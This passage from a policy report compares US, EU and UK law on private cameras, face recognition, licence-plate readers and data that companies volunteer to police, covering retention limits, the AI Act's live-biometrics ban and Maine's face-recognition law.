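- **Illinois** requires private parties to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. People can sue without proving any financial loss, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case.
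- **Portland, Oregon,** forbids businesses to use face recognition in places open to the public.
- **New York City** lets businesses collect biometric data if they post a sign at the entrance, and bans them from selling it.

These laws influence what companies offer. When Ring launched Familiar Faces, the doorbell feature that recognises visitors, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland.

Both the Illinois and New York laws have exceptions that can cover cooperation with the police. The Illinois law does not apply to government contractors when they are working for the government, so a camera company could in principle avoid the consent rule by signing a contract with a police department. In New York, a shop that records ordinary video does not need a sign if it doesn't run the images through matching software and shares them with no one except law enforcement.

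New York may go further. According to the campaign group S.T.O.P., the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, endorsed a city council bill on 5 November 2026 that would ban face recognition and other biometric surveillance in shops, sports arenas and other places open to the public. He was responding to the use of face recognition at Madison Square Garden. Even if the bill, Intro 0213, passes, police could still receive ordinary video from a shop and run their own matching software on it, unless another rule prevents them.

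The federal government has relied on consumer law instead. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. The commission alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed or accused innocent customers. The ban penalized one company for careless use, so a competitor that tested its software properly could keep using face recognition.

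### Handing data to the state

A European contributor needs a lawful reason for sharing footage as well as for recording it. The GDPR's preamble recognises a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities and in sending them the relevant data "in individual cases" or in several cases about the same crime. A shop could rely on this to share a clip of a robbery, but it would need another justification, probably in national law, to share a feed that runs all year in case something happens.

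Britain has since made such sharing easier. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation processing personal data to detect or prevent crime no longer has to weigh its interests against those of the person recorded, but it must still show that the processing is necessary.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main federal limit on voluntary disclosure in the United States. It applies to companies that carry or store communications for the public, such as phone companies, email providers and cloud services. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that Congress wanted to protect data that the Constitution might not protect because customers had handed it to a company. The report also treats the Act as relevant to chatbot histories.

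The Act also bars companies from volunteering customers' account records to the government, as it does their messages. It allows disclosure in emergencies, when the customer consents, or when the company needs to protect its own rights or property. A company does not break the law if it gives the police information because it honestly but wrongly believes somebody is about to die.

The Act does not restrain police requests to doorbell owners for footage because it has a consent exception. An owner who sends police a clip has agreed to the disclosure, and the Act gives no rights to passers-by who appear in it. The Act does restrain Ring when police approach the company directly, and OpenAI when it decides whether to report a conversation. Customers can sue over unlawful disclosures, but only if they learn of them.

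The Act also has a large gap in its treatment of records. It forbids a phone company from volunteering account records to the government but lets the company pass them to a private business. If that business is not a communications provider, the Act does not stop it from selling the records to a federal agency.

### The bill to ban purchases

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act is meant to close that gap. In 2023 the House of Representatives added a similar ban to the annual defence bill without opposition, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. The House passed the Act itself in April 2024, but the Senate rejected the same reform that month as an amendment to a surveillance law. Demand Progress (2026) explained in a coalition letter that Congress must change the statute that contains the Stored Communications Act to close the gap, although Congress has mostly debated the matter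 alongside foreign intelligence law.

The purchase ban is now part of a larger bill before the U.S. Congress, the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor, says the bill would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers. It would also renew Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications, for four years. According to the Congressional Record (2026), a senator told colleagues in April that FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed the bureau was buying location data. Modern Action's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* listed the Senate version as then in committee, with no vote scheduled.

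Sledge (2026) explains in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Section 702 expired in June 2026 without an agreement, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. In late November, some lawmakers were trying to renew it before the new Congress took office. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, objected to including the renewal in legislation that Congress could hardly refuse to pass. Privacy advocates want to use the renewal to win reforms, so the purchase ban would lose its best chance of passing if Congress renewed Section 702 without it.

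Even if it passed, the ban would reach only a small part of voluntary monitoring. Its heading in the House bill refers to purchases by federal law enforcement, so it probably would not cover a city police department's subscription to a camera network. A ban on buying also would not cover data that people give away, and most camera owners are not paid.

### State laws on plate readers

State plate-reader laws deal more directly with shared search networks. Virginia lets police keep sightings for 21 days, or longer if they need them for an investigation. Goldsticker, Flock's litigation chief, cites the 21-day limit as evidence that plate readers already operate under meaningful safeguards. Since July 2025 the state has also barred its police from sharing plate data with agencies elsewhere, which matters because outside agencies searched Virginia's data heavily.

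Retention limits differ widely between states. New Hampshire requires police to delete a sighting within three minutes unless it matches a watchlist. Suppose a commuter passes the same camera twice a day. A department that kept data for a year would have about 730 sightings of her car, and one that followed Virginia's 21-day limit would have 42. A New Hampshire department would never have more than one or two. A retention limit also protects her from hackers and the department's own officers, which a limit on sharing does not.

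These laws are weakest on private cameras. Virginia's limits apply to police agencies, so a residents' association can apparently keep sightings from its own plate reader for longer than police can, and give them to an officer who asks. California's law covers anyone who operates a plate reader, including an association or a shopping centre, and requires each operator to publish a privacy policy, secure the data and log who looks at it. California police may share plate data only with other public agencies, and the state's attorney general interprets this to exclude agencies outside California.

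Officials have started to enforce these laws. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with police in other states. Illinois forbids sharing plate data for investigations into abortion or immigration status. In August 2025 its secretary of state announced that an audit had found Flock let Customs and Border Protection search Illinois data. In both states, outside agencies already had access to the data before officials acted. A court can order a police department to stop sharing, but it has no practical way to retrieve what an officer in another state has read.

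### Running the software

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed law on what police may do with live feeds. Since February 2025 it has prohibited "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. The ban covers only systems that identify people by comparing their bodily features or behaviour, such as a face or a way of walking, with a database, and that do so at a distance and without their active involvement. "Real-time" includes short delays but not significant ones, and the European Commission considers a delay significant once the person has probably left the place.

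The European Union's *Article 5* sets out the Act's three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, such as murder, rape and armed robbery.

An exception applies only if a member state has passed a law authorising such searches. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance or, in a real emergency, receive a request within 24 hours. Police must limit the search by time, place and target, and may not take action that has adverse legal consequences for someone, such as an arrest, based only on the software's output.

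These conditions would exclude much of what happened in New Orleans. Cameras there scanned for everyone on a standing watchlist, and one arrest was for snatching a phone. The Commission gives the example of police who search one neighbourhood over a single weekend for a burglar whose face they have reconstructed from witnesses' descriptions. Despite these limits, the search is unlawful because burglary is not on the list of offences.

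### When a private system works for the police

The ban applies when police run the matching on a live feed contributed by a shop, regardless of who owns the camera. If the shop runs the matching itself, the ban applies only when it is acting on behalf of the police. In the Commission's example, a shopping mall may use matching to look for shoplifters for its own purposes under the AI Act, but not if the police have entrusted it with the task.

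The Commission defines acting "on behalf of" the police narrowly. Police must have delegated the work or asked for help in a specific case, and must also "instruct on all major aspects and supervise" it. Most of Project NOLA's alerts would probably have fallen outside this definition, because its founder chose the watchlist and police did not supervise him. An alert would come closer to meeting it if an officer had sent him the suspect's photograph. A network could therefore avoid the ban by limiting police involvement, which would also make it less accountable to the police.

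The GDPR fills much of that gap in Europe. A private operator that scans every passer-by for its own purposes needs a legal basis for handling biometric data, and the Dutch supermarket could not find one. The GDPR complements the AI Act reasonably well, since the AI Act restricts only matching for the police. An American city that copied only the AI Act's ban would leave a network like Project NOLA largely unrestricted.

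Several uses of contributed cameras remain outside the ban even when police are in charge:

- **Stored video.** Police may match a suspect's face against recordings after the event, subject to other rules.
- **Gated estates.** The Commission does not normally count the gated entrance of a fenced residential area as publicly accessible, even if the gate is unlocked.
- **Plates and clothing.** A number plate is not a bodily feature, and neither is a red jacket. Re-identification that relies on clothes, without a database of known people, probably falls outside the ban too.
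- **Installation.** Police may install cameras that are capable of face matching, even outside places of worship or doctors' surgeries, provided they do not use them for a prohibited search.

The AI Act treats matching faces in stored video as high-risk and sets extra conditions for police, including authorisation for searches that target a suspect. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 in amendments adopted this year, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, a detective who matches a face in a shop's recording must rely on national law and an EU directive on police data, which permits biometric identification only when it is strictly necessary.

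The amendments kept the ban on live biometric identification, which *EU AI Act prohibited practices* still lists among the ten banned practices. They also added two prohibitions on sexual imagery, which take effect in December 2026. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million. There has been little enforcement of the live ban so far. The Future of Privacy Forum found that regulators' earlier cases on this subject had all targeted private companies such as Clearview AI, which built a face-search tool from pictures on the internet. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A court could therefore read "on behalf of" more broadly.

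### American rules on borrowed matches

No American federal law limits police face matching in this way. Some state laws do, and the useful ones cover results that police get from others. The clearest is Maine's 2021 law, which forbids officials to use face recognition software, to request, access or possess face recognition results, or to make agreements with outsiders to obtain face recognition. But police may ask the FBI or the state's driving licence bureau for a match if they have probable cause to believe that the person in an image committed a serious crime.

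That wording would settle the New Orleans argument over whether an officer who sends a photograph to Project NOLA has "used" face recognition, because in Maine the request itself would break the law. The wording would also bar an officer from passing a doorbell clip to a shop owner with face-matching software. Montana instead allows face searches only for serious crimes and generally requires a warrant.

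These laws suit contributed footage because they apply regardless of who owns the camera. A resident can still send in a clip of a burglary, and police can watch it and show it to witnesses. The laws' main limitation is that they cover only faces. Maine's face recognition law does not apply when a detective searches the same footage for a green backpack or traces a car through a license plate database.

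### Using the result

Rules on later use apply after police have obtained information, and they mainly concern whether anyone can check how police use it. The simplest is a duty to keep records. Under the Stored Communications Act, the US attorney general must report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures that the Justice Department received. No such federal duty applies to local police, who are more likely than the Justice Department to call Ring about a missing child or to get a call from OpenAI. Virginia requires police departments to keep an audit trail of their license plate searches and to report on them each year.

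The EU will publish annual totals for live biometric searches, including how many requests judges approved. The Commission says these reports must leave out sensitive operational data, which could include the locations and cameras involved. Residents may therefore learn how often police in their country ran these searches without learning whether their local shopping centre supplied the images.

Defendants need more specific information. Washington State requires agencies that used face recognition on a criminal defendant to tell the defendant before trial. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reached a similar result without a special statute. Detectives had sent a security video image to the New York police, whose software returned the defendant as a possible match. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of the software, including its error rates, even though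 another police force had run the search.

This reasoning is less certain to apply to a private network. Prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence held by people who act on the government's behalf, so a defence lawyer would first have to show that the network's operator was acting for the government. A notice rule that covered every match police relied on, whoever produced it, would avoid that dispute. It would still help only people whom prosecutors charge, so someone whom police stopped because of a false match and then released would not be notified.

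Police have the strongest reason to obey a rule when breaking it can make evidence inadmissible, because they could then lose the case. Maine makes face recognition results inadmissible if officials obtained them unlawfully, but the Stored Communications Act does not let courts exclude evidence merely because a company broke the Act. If a company unlawfully gives police a customer's messages, the customer may be able to sue the company, but needs a constitutional argument to keep the messages out of a trial.

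A lawsuit can also produce rules on later use, as one did in Detroit. In 2020 the city's police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a still from a shop's security video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or put a matched person in a photo line-up without independent evidence against them. The department also had to review its earlier cases. The settlement covers volunteered pictures, including those from Project Green Light, but it binds only Detroit's police, and a court can enforce it for only four years.

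### How the rules fit each kind of sharing

| Form of sharing | Europe and Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Camera registry | Data protection law applies if the camera films a public space | Almost no limit until police ask for footage |
| Footage request | A clip about one crime is an expected use | The owner's consent is enough, though a few states limit face matching afterwards |
| Live feed integration | Continuous sharing needs its own legal basis, and police face the live matching ban | Mostly city surveillance ordinances, where they exist |
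| Shared search network | Data protection law applies, but the AI Act's live ban does not cover plates | State plate-reader laws, which often omit private owners |
| Privately run network | Strict limits on biometrics, with the AI Act's ban if police direct the work | Biometrics laws in a few places, and Maine's ban on receiving matches |
| Firm-initiated disclosure | The firm needs a legal basis, which a report of a specific crime can supply | Stored Communications Act, with its emergency exception |

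American rules are weakest for the arrangements that give police the most continuous access. If a shop is in a state with no face recognition law and a city with no surveillance ordinance, little more than the agreement the owner signed governs its live feed to police. After *Chatrie*, courts may eventually apply the Constitution to some of these arrangements.

### Limits that companies set themselves

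In such places, people depend on the companies for protection. Goldsticker writes that Flock has built protections into its system, including login controls, audit records and user accountability. Ring's new encryption may limit disclosure of a customer's footage more than any American statute does.

A company can also reverse its own limits on monitoring. Axon announced in 2019 that it would not put face matching on its body cameras, after its ethics board advised against it. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that had the feature. Ring closed its tools for police requests and later opened new ones. These changes did not require repealing a law, and the people recorded by the cameras had no vote on them.

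A published promise has some legal force while it is in effect. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and Ring paid $5.8 million in 2023 to settle allegations that included letting staff and contractors watch private videos. But a company that announces a new policy before following it has not necessarily deceived anyone. Consumer law also protects customers better than passers-by, who never saw the promise or bought anything because of it.

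### The case against tighter rules

Police most often object that retention limits destroy evidence. After the robbery in *Chatrie*, detectives spent more than three weeks without a suspect before they asked Google for data. Under Virginia's present rule, plate sightings from the day of the robbery would have been deleted by then unless somebody had saved them. Detectives can save sightings from near the scene as soon as they hear of a crime, but that doesn't help if another road becomes important only a month later, or if a victim takes six weeks to report an assault.

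The objection is weaker against rules that require permission than against rules that require data to be deleted. The Congressional Research Service describes a child exploitation case in which investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, the investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed the question. Having to ask a judge did not leave them without a lead, although the warrant still raises concerns because it started with words and sought the unknown person who had typed them.

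That example is a weaker defense of face matching when time is short. Police looking for an abducted child may have only minutes, and getting a judge's approval takes longer than texting someone like Lagarde in New Orleans. The European rule lets police request approval after the search in such cases, but a department with no one available to write the request at night may still hesitate to search.

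A camera owner who films a thief on the front step should be able to show the police, and American courts are likely to treat a ban on sharing the footage as a restriction on speech. After Arkansas outlawed most private license plate readers in 2013, Digital Recognition Network, a company that collects plate sightings, sued on free speech grounds. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2015 because the company had sued officials who did not enforce the law, so the speech question remained open.

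A good reason to prefer rules on the police to rules on contributors is that limiting face searches, or how long a department keeps a clip, does not prevent anyone from speaking. Such limits may disappoint an owner who wanted police to do everything possible with the footage, but witnesses have never been able to decide how officers investigate. Biometrics laws do restrict the shop itself, but they restrict its scanning of customers, not what it may tell the police.

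The cost of staffing audits is a more practical problem. Nearly half of American local police departments have fewer than ten full-time officers. Such a department has nobody to spare for reading search logs, and the chief who would review them may have run many of the searches. Automatic deletion suits small departments much better because the vendor can set the retention period once for every customer. A state that requires audits of its smallest departments would probably have to pay for a shared auditor or accept reports that nobody has checked.
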